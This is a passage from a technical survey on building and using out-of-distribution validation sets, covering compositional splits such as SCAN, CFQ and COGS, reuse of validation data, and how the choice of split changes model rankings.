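| 0.8 | 7.5 points |
| 0.4 | 3.7 points |
| −0.3 | −2.8 points |

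An OOD validation set is better than an IID one when its $r$ is higher, but a shifted set does not always have a higher $r$. This depends most directly on how closely the validation shift resembles the test shift. In the studies of tabular data, the validation period came just before the test period, so most of what had changed since training had changed in both. In Colored MNIST, the held-out domain often differed from the training data in the opposite direction from the test domain, which made $r$ negative for any network that had learned something. Similarly, among Weber and colleagues' copying networks, the seeds that did best on long inputs tended to do worst on repeated symbols.

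Noise in the validation score also lowers $r$. Suppose a shifted validation set of 50 examples matches the test distribution exactly. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 5.7 points, which is larger than the 5-point differences between the candidates, and this noise alone lowers $r$ to about 0.66. A large IID set with a correlation of 0.8 would then be better for choosing a model. With 5,000 shifted examples, the standard error falls to 0.6 points and $r$ rises above 0.99.

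After that, extra examples of the same kind add almost nothing. When Rubachev and colleagues enlarged their OOD validation sets from 5,000 rows to 40,000, the results of the MLPs selected on them barely changed. Ten thousand images of one combination measure very precisely how a model handles that combination, but if performance varies a good deal between combinations, the developer needs more combinations. The same applies to hospitals and years.

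A developer with many shifted examples could train on some of them instead of using them all for validation. Rubachev and colleagues tried this with TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from a table of labelled examples and has no separate selection step. Adding the OOD validation rows to its table improved its OOD results, and adding more rows improved them further. But its results still got worse as the number of ordinary training rows grew, whereas MLPs that used the same OOD rows only for selection stayed stable or improved. Neither use of the rows is clearly better, and how to split them between training and selection remains an open problem.

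The amount of training data affects the $r$ of the IID set. At small training sizes, the models that do best in distribution also tend to do best after the shift, so selecting a model by IID validation sacrifices little OOD performance. With more data, that correlation can weaken or change sign, though not at any fixed number of rows. To make this happen at smaller training sizes, Rubachev and colleagues strengthened the shift, for example by training only on flights from the first months of the pandemic and testing on flights from 2024. TabPFN's OOD results then declined at training sizes well below a million rows.

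## How is a generalization validation set built, and what can go wrong with it?

A generalization validation set helps only if its shift from the training data resembles the shift in the final test. Developers usually create this shift by setting a cutoff on size, holding out combinations of parts, or dividing the data by source. If a program generates the data from known rules, they can also maximize a numerical measure of how much the combinations differ between the training and validation sets.

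### Cutoffs on length or depth

To split data by size, a developer picks a measure, such as output length or depth of nesting, and sets two cutoffs. Examples up to the first cutoff go into the training set, those between the two go into the validation set, and the rest form the test set. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, divided three tasks in this way:

| Task | Training | Generalization validation | Generalization test |
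|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | 1–5 operations | 6–8 | 9–10 |
| Nested arithmetic | Depth up to 5 | 6 | 7–8 |
| ListOps | Depth up to 5 | 6 | 7–8 |

In table lookup, the model applies a chain of arbitrary functions to a symbol. In the arithmetic task, it evaluates expressions such as ((4*7)+2) and keeps only the last digit. In ListOps, it evaluates nested operations on lists of digits, such as taking the maximum or the median.

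An example's size has to reflect the computation it requires. A ListOps example that looks deep may be easy, because the maximum of a list of digits that contains a 9 is always 9, and a network can skip any lists nested inside it. Csordás and colleagues therefore kept only examples that require computation down to the stated depth. They also capped every ListOps set at 50 tokens, so the test examples are nested more deeply than the training examples without exceeding the training length limit.

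A cutoff can also remove whole combinations from training, as SCAN's 22-action cutoff did. To avoid this, a developer can list the short combinations in the test examples and check that each one occurs in training.

### Held-out combinations

For a split by combination, the developer lists the parts and decides which pairings to withhold. Ten shapes and ten colours make 100 pairings. The developer might hold out 20 of them, ten for validation and ten for the final test, and check that every shape and every colour still appears in several training pairings. The developer must also remove any longer example that contains a held-out pairing from the training set.

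The validation and test sets need different combinations of color and shape, not just different images. If both contain red cubes, the developer tunes on a combination that is supposed to be new at test time.

Natural data don't come with a list of parts, so the developer has to define them. In VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about photographs, the parts are each question's opening words and its answer. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes how the dataset's creators sorted the questions into 65 types by their opening words and grouped examples with the same type and answer. They then assigned each group at random to training or test, making sure that most words in the test questions also occurred in training. A question type whose usual answer is "yes" in training may therefore have mostly "no" answers in the test set.

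### Splits by person, site or date

Many real datasets record where each example came from. The developer chooses a unit, such as a patient, hospital, camera or month, and puts all the examples from each unit in the same set.

*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies this to models that recognize activities from wearable sensors. Its four kinds of split test a model on new people, a new sensor position on the body, a different dataset, and a different time period. The paper gives the example of a fall detector for the elderly. It would be unethical to make large numbers of old people fall to collect training data, so the detector has to work on people unlike those it was trained on.

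Keeping units whole matters because developers cut sensor recordings into short windows, and neighbouring windows from one person are nearly identical. A random split would put near-copies of the training examples into the test set. But whole units can be scarce. The six datasets in HAROOD have between 8 and 36 people each, so a validation set may contain many thousands of windows but only two or three people.

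A split by source also gives the developer little control over what changes. A new hospital may have different machines, patients and staff habits, and the developer can't tell from a drop in accuracy which of these caused it.

### Maximum compound divergence

The other methods vary one property the developer chose in advance. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) wanted to split the data so that combinations in the training and test sets were as different as possible overall, and to measure that difference. They built CFQ, the dataset of questions and database queries, for this purpose. A program generates each question from a set of 443 rules and records which ones it used.

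An atom is a single rule, such as the one that supplies the verb "directed". A compound is a set of rules applied together, such as the verb "directed" in a question that begins with "who". A good split should keep the atoms about equally common in training and test while making the compounds in the two sets as different as possible. If the atoms were not balanced, a model might fail because it had hardly seen some of the words.

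Keysers and colleagues measure how much the two sets overlap. Let $p_k$ be the share of the $k$-th atom or compound in the training set, and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The overlap, known as the Chernoff coefficient, is

$$C_\alpha = \sum_k q_k^{\,1-\alpha}\, p_k^{\,\alpha}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The divergences are

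$$\mathcal{D}_A = 1 - C_{0.5} \;\text{ for atoms}, \qquad \mathcal{D}_C = 1 - C_{0.1} \;\text{ for compounds.}$$

The low exponent for compounds makes the measure depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. $p_k^{0.1}$ is 0 for a compound absent from the training set and already 0.74 for one that makes up 5% of it.

For example, two question forms ("Who … Inception?" and "Did Nolan … Inception?") and two verbs ("direct" and "produce") combine into four compounds. The table shows each compound's share of the training set and of the test set for four possible splits.

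| Split | Who + direct | Did + produce | Who + produce | Did + direct | $\mathcal{D}_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% | 0 |
| Two compounds rare in training | 45% / 5% | 45% / 5% | 5% / 45% | 5% / 45% | 0.15 |
| Half of the test is new | 50% / 25% | 50% / 25% | 0% / 25% | 0% / 25% | 0.46 |
| All of the test is new | 50% / 0% | 50% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 1 |

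For the third split, the coefficient is $2 \times 0.5^{0.1} \times 0.25^{0.9} \approx 0.54$, so the divergence is 0.46. The atom divergence is 0 in every row, because each question form and each verb makes up half of both sets.

Suppose the developer instead trained only on "direct" and tested only on "produce". The compound divergence would again be 1, but the atom divergence would be 0.5. A model could fail this test just because it had never seen the word "produce".

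Real questions contain compounds of many sizes, with small ones inside larger ones. To avoid double-counting, Keysers and colleagues give a compound little weight if it nearly always occurs within the same larger compound.

They then build the split with a greedy algorithm. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to them in turn, each time choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, without planning ahead. It sometimes removes an example to escape a dead end. The first example is random, so repeated runs produce different splits. Maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits make $\mathcal{D}_C$ as high as possible while keeping $\mathcal{D}_A$ at or below 0.02.

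| Way of splitting CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| New question patterns in the test | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| New query patterns in the test | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Longer questions in the test | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Longer queries in the test | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.69–0.71 |

Holding out whole sentence patterns hardly changes the mix of compounds. The three networks Keysers and colleagues tested scored 97 to 99% on the random split and 15 to 19% on the MCD splits. Across many splits with intermediate divergences, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11 to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) mentions later work that found the same decline in architectures designed for compositional generalization.

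Compound divergence doesn't capture everything that makes a split hard. The networks did worse on the split by query length than its modest divergence would predict. The method also needs a record of the rules used to generate each example, which ordinary text doesn't have.

### Pairing the validation and test sets

Csordás and colleagues propose that the IID split and the generalization split in future datasets each have a validation set and a test set. They add that the generalization test set could be harder than the generalization validation set. Developers could then measure progress on the validation set, but a model tuned too closely to it would do badly on the test set.

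Take the addition of two numbers with the same number of digits:

| Set | Digits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–10 | Fit the weights |
| IID validation | 1–10 | Check that training works |
| IID test | 1–10 | Report accuracy on familiar lengths |
| Generalization validation | 11–15 | Choose settings, seeds and checkpoints |
| Generalization test | 16–25 | Report accuracy on new lengths, once |

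The developer should draw the number of digits first and then the digits themselves, because drawing whole numbers at random from the range below ten billion would give ten-digit numbers 90% of the time. Only 100 pairs of one-digit numbers exist, so a large training set would contain all of them and the IID test would include sums the model had already seen. The developer can prevent this overlap by assigning each pair to either the training set or the IID test before sampling.

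Longer numbers also tend to contain longer runs of carries, because a carry passes through any column whose two digits sum to 9, which happens in a tenth of columns. A model may fail on 20-digit sums because of these runs rather than the length itself. Scoring sums with no carries separately would show which is the cause.

Now suppose that three models produce these invented results:

| Model | IID validation | 11–15 digits | 16–25 digits |
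|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 35% | 2% |
| B | 100% | 88% | 70% |
| C | 100% | 93% | 20% |

The IID scores don't distinguish the models. Using the generalization validation set, the developer rules out A and chooses C, although B would have done better on the final test. If the final test had also used 11 to 15 digits, the developer would have reported about 93% and might have concluded that C had learned to add. The harder test shows that whatever C learned stops working soon after 15 digits.

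However, a model can score low on a harder test either because the developer overfitted the validation examples or because the model does not generalize to longer numbers. Testing it on a fresh sample of 11- to 15-digit sums would distinguish these causes. If C scored about 93% on those too, overfitting to the particular validation examples would not explain the low score.

*The Neural Data Router* used much the same setup, and its results show why a developer needs more than the IID set. The paper introduces a Transformer whose layers can pass a token on unchanged until it needs processing, and whose attention favours the nearest match. On nested arithmetic, the ordinary Transformer scored 98% on IID data and 47% on the generalization test, while the new design scored 100% and 98%.

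An experiment on the number of layers suggests that a model can pass validation and still do poorly on a harder test. On table lookup, versions of the new network with 8, 10, 12 and 14 layers all scored 100% on IID data. On chains of nine or ten operations, with the functions listed in the order they are applied, they scored 23%, 75%, 100% and 100%. Csordás and colleagues estimate that the network needs about one layer per operation plus a couple more. By that estimate, ten layers are enough for the longest validation examples, which have eight operations, but too few for the test.

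Length and depth have a natural order, so it is easy to make the test set harder than the validation set. For new combinations, which have no such order, Csordás and colleagues suggest using several datasets that pose the same generalization problem, reserving some for development and others for testing.

### Does tuning on shifted data give away the answer?

CFQ has a validation set for its MCD splits, drawn from the same distribution as the test set, but Keysers and colleagues advise against tuning on it. Hyperparameters tuned on this shifted set carry information about the test distribution, so the test score measures only whether an architecture can be made to generalize in one particular way that its developer knows. To measure how well a model generalizes to a test distribution that its developer doesn't know, they recommend tuning on a random split.

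Developers who have no shifted validation set often tune on the test set instead. VQA-CP came without a validation set, and Teney, Kafle and colleagues found that almost all of the methods published for it had used the test set for model selection. The dataset also puts whole groups of answers in either the training set or the test set, so an answer that is common for a question type in training is usually rare in the test, and vice versa. Many methods exploited this pattern.

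To test how well a program could score using this knowledge alone, they wrote one that ignores the image and reads only the question's opening words. It picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on questions about numbers, while none of the published methods they compared exceeded 73% on the former or 32% on the latter. It scored almost zero on more open questions.

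They also trained a network with a penalty for giving the right answer when the question came with an unrelated image. They chose the strength of the penalty by the test score, as others had done:

| Network | Held-out training data | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7% | 38.8% |
| Moderate penalty | 59.3% | 51.2% |
| Strong penalty | 54.2% | 55.4% |

The strong penalty gives a higher test score than any published method in the comparison, the best of which scored 52.0%. But most of its advantage over the moderate penalty comes from yes/no and number questions, where guessing the opposite of the usual answer raises the score. It does slightly worse than the moderate penalty on the open questions.

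These results also support Keysers and colleagues. A separate validation set with the same reversal of answers would have favoured the strong penalty too. Keeping the validation and test examples separate stops a developer from fitting the test examples, but the developer can still fit the shift that both sets share. To prevent that, the validation shift has to differ from the test shift, as it does in the addition example.

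Tuning on IID data alone avoids both problems, but it gives no basis for choosing between models that tie on that data. A researcher could report two scores, one for the settings that did best on IID data and one for the settings that did best on the generalization validation set. The first would estimate performance when the shift is unknown, and the second would estimate what the architecture can achieve when the developer knows roughly what the shift will be.

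### How repeated use wears out a validation set

Developers usually look at a validation score, change the model and validate it again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this adaptive reuse, because each new model depends on earlier scores on the same data.

Suppose a task has two equally likely labels that nobody can predict, so every model's true accuracy is 50%. A developer writes 500 programs that guess at random, fixes them all in advance, and scores each one on the same 1,000 validation examples. The best will score about 55% by luck, which is an ordinary effect of multiple testing.

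Suppose the developer then uses these scores to build a final model, reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 500. Each program is now right slightly more than half the time on the validation examples, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final model scores about 71% on the validation set, but its accuracy on new data is still 50%.

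The mathematics shows the same contrast. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number of examples needed to score $T$ models, all to within $\varepsilon$ of their true loss, with probability $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The formula applies when the models don't depend on earlier scores. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, it requires about 18,400 examples for one model and 53,000 for 1,000 models. If each model depends on earlier scores, the simplest safe method is to collect a fresh set for each model, which would take about 53 million examples for 1,000 models.

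Without fresh data, the guarantee weakens quickly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that with $n$ examples, the possible error grows like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ models fixed in advance, but exponentially faster in $k$ when the developer uses earlier results to choose later models. Once the number of these adaptive queries reaches the number of examples, the standard guarantee is useless. An automated search could reach that point in a single run on ListOps, whose generalization validation set has 1,000 sequences.

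This is a worst case, and ordinary developers aren't trying to exploit the scores. Recht and colleagues found little sign of overfitting to the ImageNet test set after years of reuse. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) offers a partial explanation. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of labels, and ImageNet has 1,000. A two-label generalization set such as HANS should therefore be easier to overfit.

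Teney, Kafle and colleagues point out that the best hyperparameters for a shifted test set are likely to differ greatly from the best ones for the training data, so tuning on the test set can inflate the score much more than it would on an IID split.

One way to keep a held-out set useful for longer is to reveal less about it. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls what the developer learns from the held-out data. If a model's score on the held-out set is close to its training score, the algorithm reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it gives a deliberately noisy answer. The number of queries it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of queries where the two scores differ stays within a limit that grows with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) restricts the feedback further,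 to a yes or a no.

Thresholdout would not work well with a generalization validation set as its holdout. Scores on the training data and the shifted data nearly always differ, so almost every query would use up some of the limited allowance. It would be better to split the shifted data randomly into two halves, one that the developer can use freely and one that can be accessed only through Thresholdout. A difference between the scores on the two halves would then be a sign of overfitting again.

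When a program generates the data, the developer can avoid overfitting to specific validation examples by generating new ones for every round. But if every new set uses 11- to 15-digit sums, the developer can still overfit to those lengths.

### Does success on one shift carry over to another?

The hardest objection to generalization validation is that a model may handle the validation shift well and still fail on a different one. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this with natural language inference, the task behind MNLI and HANS. They took models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, and fine-tuned each on examples from either MNLI or SNLI, an inference dataset based on image captions. They then evaluated each model on its training dataset and seven others.

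Three of the datasets, HANS, ANLI and PAWS, contain examples designed to fool models. PAWS, for instance, consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Boglioni and colleagues removed the "neutral" examples from the data, so guessing scores 50% everywhere. These are the results for the largest model of each family after training on SNLI:

| Test data | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
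|---|---|---|
| SNLI (IID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE (general) | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A developer who validated OPT on MNLI would conclude that it generalizes well, although it does no better than guessing on PAWS. The choice between OPT and OLMo2 also depends on the validation set, because OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS.

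A comparison of different models can't show whether the shifts themselves are related, because a model that is better overall tends to score higher on everything. The same is true of early and late checkpoints. Boglioni and colleagues therefore measured accuracy at several checkpoints during fine-tuning and removed the part that in-distribution accuracy could predict. For each OOD dataset $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, and calculated how far each checkpoint $t$ was above or below it:

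$$e_t^d = s_t^{\text{ood}:d} - f^d(s_t^{\text{ind}}), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

The partial correlation $\rho$ is positive if checkpoints that do better than expected on one dataset also tend to do better than expected on the other. A developer relies on this when using a shifted validation set to choose among checkpoints with the same IID score.

The partial correlations followed no stable pattern. The same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. Larger models didn't have consistently stronger correlations, and neither training dataset gave clearer results than the other. Whether one shift can stand in for another seems to depend on the model as well as on the two shifts.

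The study is limited to one task and to models fine-tuned on at most 128 examples, with a method that trains only a small number of added weights. Each result comes from three runs, and some results varied widely between runs. For example, the largest OLMo2 model trained on MNLI averaged 82% on SNLI, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the models had seen any of the test data in pretraining.

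OPT scored near 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, which is close to guessing, so much of the variation between its checkpoints there may be noise. Noise would produce weak correlations with unstable signs even if the underlying abilities were related. The inference datasets also differ from one another in many ways. The results are therefore weak evidence about closely related shifts, such as 11- to 15-digit sums and 16- to 25-digit sums.

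Even so, they are a good reason not to rely on a single shifted set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include several splits that vary in the kind and severity of shift. A developer could validate on some of these and keep at least one kind of shift for the final test.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Sometimes a developer has only unlabeled data from the place where the model will be used. For example, a new hospital can supply thousands of scans long before doctors have time to label them. Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating a model's accuracy from such data.

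One of the simplest methods is average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model is right on 90% of its labelled IID validation examples. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed, say 0.7. If only 60% of the new hospital's scans exceed 0.7, ATC predicts 60% accuracy on those scans. Another method estimates accuracy from how often different models agree on the new data.

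In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
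| Re-collected ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA portraits, rare group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, rare group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Earlier studies had mostly tested the methods on artificial corruptions, where they do well. They do much worse on many natural shifts, especially when the shift breaks a spurious correlation. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, most of the blond people in the training data are women. Networks tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a method that relies on confidence counts these errors as correct. Yu and colleagues suggest that this overconfidence may explain the failures on all three of their datasets of this kind.

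The label-free methods also tend to be least useful when IID accuracy is a poor guide, which is when a developer most needs them. On Camelyon17, for example, ranking the models by agreement would tend to put the worse ones first. On the re-collected ImageNet images, IID accuracy already ranks the models almost perfectly, so a developer has little need for another method.

A small labelled sample avoids misplaced confidence. With 300 randomly chosen scans from the new hospital, a developer can measure an accuracy of about 80% to within roughly 4.5 points, with 95% confidence. That is too imprecise to distinguish models with similar accuracy, but it would easily reveal a model whose accuracy had fallen to chance.

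## How does the choice of split change which models appear to make progress?

Lake and Baroni's best network for SCAN's "add jump" split got 1.2% of the test commands right. Within three years, researchers had designed several methods that scored 98% or more. Those papers were only limited evidence that neural networks had learned to combine familiar words in new ways, because most of their results came from one small artificial language.

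### Methods built for SCAN

*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee et al., 2020) tested one of these methods, CGPS, on the questions and database queries of CFQ. CGPS keeps two representations of each command. The network uses one to translate each word on its own, so "jump" always becomes JUMP. It uses the other, which covers the whole command, to choose which word to translate at each step. What CGPS learns from "run twice" therefore applies to "jump twice", even if it has only seen "jump" alone.

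The table compares CGPS with general-purpose networks, including two sizes of T5, a Transformer that Google pretrained on a large body of text. The MCD columns show averages over each dataset's maximum compound divergence splits.

| Model | SCAN, add jump | SCAN, length | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 17.8% |
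| CGPS | 98.8% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| T5-base | 99.5% | 14.4% | 15.4% | 31.2% |
| T5-11B | 98.3% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 40.9% |

CGPS nearly solves "add jump" but scores less than half as much as an ordinary Transformer on CFQ. This may be because CGPS assumes that every output token corresponds to an input word. That holds in SCAN, but a database query contains tokens such as SELECT that correspond to no word in the question, and Furrer and colleagues had to pad the questions with extra tokens to run CGPS at all. Poor settings are an unlikely explanation, because they tuned CGPS for CFQ.

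Two other SCAN methods, LANE and Synth, scored 100% on both the "add jump" and length splits. Furrer and colleagues didn't run them on CFQ and expected both to need substantial changes first, so the result for CGPS doesn't show that every SCAN method fails outside SCAN.

The table also gives opposite answers about model size. Going from T5-base to T5-11B raises accuracy on CFQ by ten points and lowers it on SCAN's length split by twelve. (The SCAN length score for T5-11B comes from a single run.)

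*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) moved from artificial language to questions written by people. It used GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and Spider, which pairs questions with SQL database queries. Because human-written questions have no recorded rules, its MCD splits were based only on the structure of the queries.

The paper's method, NQG, searches for the smallest grammar that explains the training examples. On SCAN, it finds rules such as one that turns "X thrice" into "X X X".

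| Split | NQG | T5-base |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 100% | 14.4% |
| SCAN, MCD | 100% | 15.4% |
| GeoQuery, standard | 76.8% | 92.9% |
| GeoQuery, length | 37.4% | 39.1% |
| GeoQuery, MCD | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| Spider, random | 1.3% | 82.0% |
| Spider, length | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Spider, MCD | 0.5% | 60.9% |

NQG fails on Spider because the parts of an SQL query don't line up with phrases in the question. Its grammar produces an answer for only 1.5% of the test questions in the random split. On GeoQuery's MCD split, it produces an answer for 44% of the questions, and 94% of those answers are right. Shaw and colleagues therefore combined NQG with T5, using T5's answer only when NQG produces none. The hybrid scores 100% on the SCAN splits and 52.2% on GeoQuery's length split, but it does no better than T5 alone on Spider. Its average rank of 1.0 among five approaches covers only SCAN and GeoQuery.

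### From SCAN to translation

Chaabouni and colleagues asked whether a network designed to do well on SCAN would also translate better. They gave the Transformer a gate that controls how much each attention layer contributes, and combined the gate with one of three changes that favour nearby words. The translation columns give BLEU, a standard score based on overlap with a reference translation.

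| Change to the Transformer | Add jump | German to English | Nepali to English | English to Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 34.64 | 7.94 | 4.43 |
| Gate, convolutions instead of self-attention | 25.7% | 33.44 | 7.59 | 4.63 |
| Gate, fixed attention span | 33.6% | 34.32 | 7.44 | 4.12 |
| Gate, learned preferences for distances | 43.0% | 34.66 | 8.40 | 5.01 |

All three changes help a great deal on SCAN. None of them noticeably improves German-to-English translation when training data is plentiful. When data is scarce, the last change improves translation between German and English in both directions, and it did the same for Sinhala. The fixed span raised the SCAN score tenfold but made translation worse in all four low-resource directions.

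Chaabouni and colleagues also built a translation test that resembles "add jump". Some French adjectives go before the noun and others after it. Eight nouns appeared in training with only one adjective each, and the test paired them with adjectives that take the other position. The ordinary Transformer included both the correct noun and adjective in 64% of its translations, compared with 73% for the network with learned distance preferences.

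The comparison is slightly uneven because, for the low-resource languages, the researchers tried two settings of the ordinary Transformer, while the full grid for a modified network has 54. But the network with a fixed span had an equally large grid and still did worse than the Transformer, so extra tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. One SCAN-inspired change does seem to help translation when data are scarce or when the test has the same structure as SCAN's. A researcher could not have predicted from SCAN scores alone how the three changes would affect translation.

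### Benchmarks for the same ability

Even two splits of the same kind can rank methods in opposite orders. CGPS beats T5-base on SCAN's length split, 20.3% to 14.4%, but Shaw and colleagues found that T5-base beats CGPS on GeoQuery's length split, 39.1% to 9.3%.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, measured how common such disagreements are. They trained six kinds of model on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, four of them IID. For each pair of splits, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation:

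$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both splits rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders (ignoring ties). A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

| Splits compared | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| The same split, with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Two splits of human-written data | 0.54 |
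| The same dataset, split in different ways | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, split in the same way | 0.32 |
| Two splits of artificial data | 0.22 |
| One human-written, one artificial | 0.19 |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that two splits agree about which of two models is better roughly 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Retraining the models with new seeds gives 88% agreement, so seeds explain only part of the disagreement between splits. Using the same type of split does not ensure agreement either. Length splits of the four datasets should all test productivity, but their average correlation was 0.16.

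Only ten of the 153 pairs of splits had a correlation of at least 0.7, and five of those include an IID split. For example, model rankings on GeoQuery's IID test set and Spider's MCD split had a correlation of 0.83. For these six models, an IID test on human-written questions predicted generalization on other human-written questions better than most of the splits designed to measure it.

Six models give only 15 pairs to compare, so the individual correlations are rough. On several SCAN splits, three or four of the models also score close to zero, so their order must be largely noise. Sun and colleagues checked whether the hardest splits had lower correlations and found no relation, which suggests that low scores are not the main cause of low correlations.

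The words used in a split also affect how models rank. When the researchers replaced words in SCAN's "turn left" split with invented strings of letters, the new ranking had a correlation below 0.3 with the old one. The pretrained models lost accuracy, while the networks trained from scratch did not.

### The same meanings in another notation

A benchmark's output format can also affect which models seem to generalize. In COGS, each variable in a logical form consists of an "x", an underscore and a number. The "x" and underscore are always the same, so removing them doesn't change the meaning. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) removed them and retrained a Transformer with 20 seeds.

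| COGS test sentences | Original notation | Number only |
|---|---|---|
| Name seen only as an isolated word, now an object | 62.4% | 81.1% |
| Name seen only as a subject, now an object | 74.4% | 91.9% |
| All 21 cases | 81.3% | 83.6% |

Wu and colleagues think word frequency is the cause. In the original training data, a comma is followed by "x" 44,846 times and by "Emma", the most common name, 4,279 times. A network that has to write a name after a comma is therefore strongly biased toward writing "x" instead. Without the "x" prefix, many different numbers fill those 44,846 places.

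Wu and colleagues also examined modified subjects, such as "The cake on the table burned", on which sequence-to-sequence networks had always scored about 0%. COGS numbers its variables by word position, and the phrases that modify objects in training come late in the sentence, so they are always paired with high numbers. They changed some training sentences to break that link. In one experiment they moved objects to the front and inserted "um", and in another they added phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to subjects and objects.

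| Training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some objects moved to the front, with "um" | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| "Painting the spaceship" phrases added | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same phrases, labelled like "on the table" | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Every version of the data tests modified subjects, but the two networks tie on the original, the Transformer leads after one change, and the LSTM leads after the other. A researcher who used only the original benchmark would have seen both models fail equally badly. The changes also make the task easier, because they affect the training examples as well as the notation.

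One of the paper's reviewers worried that researchers might now keep reformatting the data until scores went up. Wu and colleagues accept that this is a risk but argue that a gain is legitimate if the new logical forms mean exactly the same as the old ones. They give an earlier variable-free version of COGS as an example that fails this condition. It represents "A zebra needs to walk" as `need(agent=zebra,xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`, which doesn't specify that the same zebra is the agent of both verbs. Models score much higher on that version, partly because it omits this difficult information.

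ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, drops the prefix, numbers the variables at random and accepts any answer that differs from the correct one only in variable names or ordering. The LSTM and the Transformer both still score near 100% on its IID test, but on modified subjects the LSTM averages 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%.

### Random and time-based splits

Researchers have mostly compared methods for tabular data on random splits. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and found 11 with leaks, where faulty preparation or near-duplicate rows give the model information about the answers. Among the datasets without such problems, 53 probably change over time, but only 15 include the timestamps needed for a time-based split.

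On eight industrial datasets with timestamps, methods ranked differently under random and time-based splits. XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees, had a smaller lead when the test data came from a later period than the training data. Most of the newer neural networks, which had beaten simpler ones on older benchmarks, showed no advantage on the time-based splits. Tree methods and plain networks with a better encoding of numbers did best. The time-based split may not be the only reason, because these datasets also have a median of 261 features, compared with 10 to 23 in the earlier benchmarks.

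A random split can be appropriate even for data that change over time. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same records of card transactions. One wants to find past frauds that nobody noticed. A random split suits this task because the transactions to check come from the same period as the labelled ones. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and needs a test set from after the training period. The best model may differ between the two tasks.

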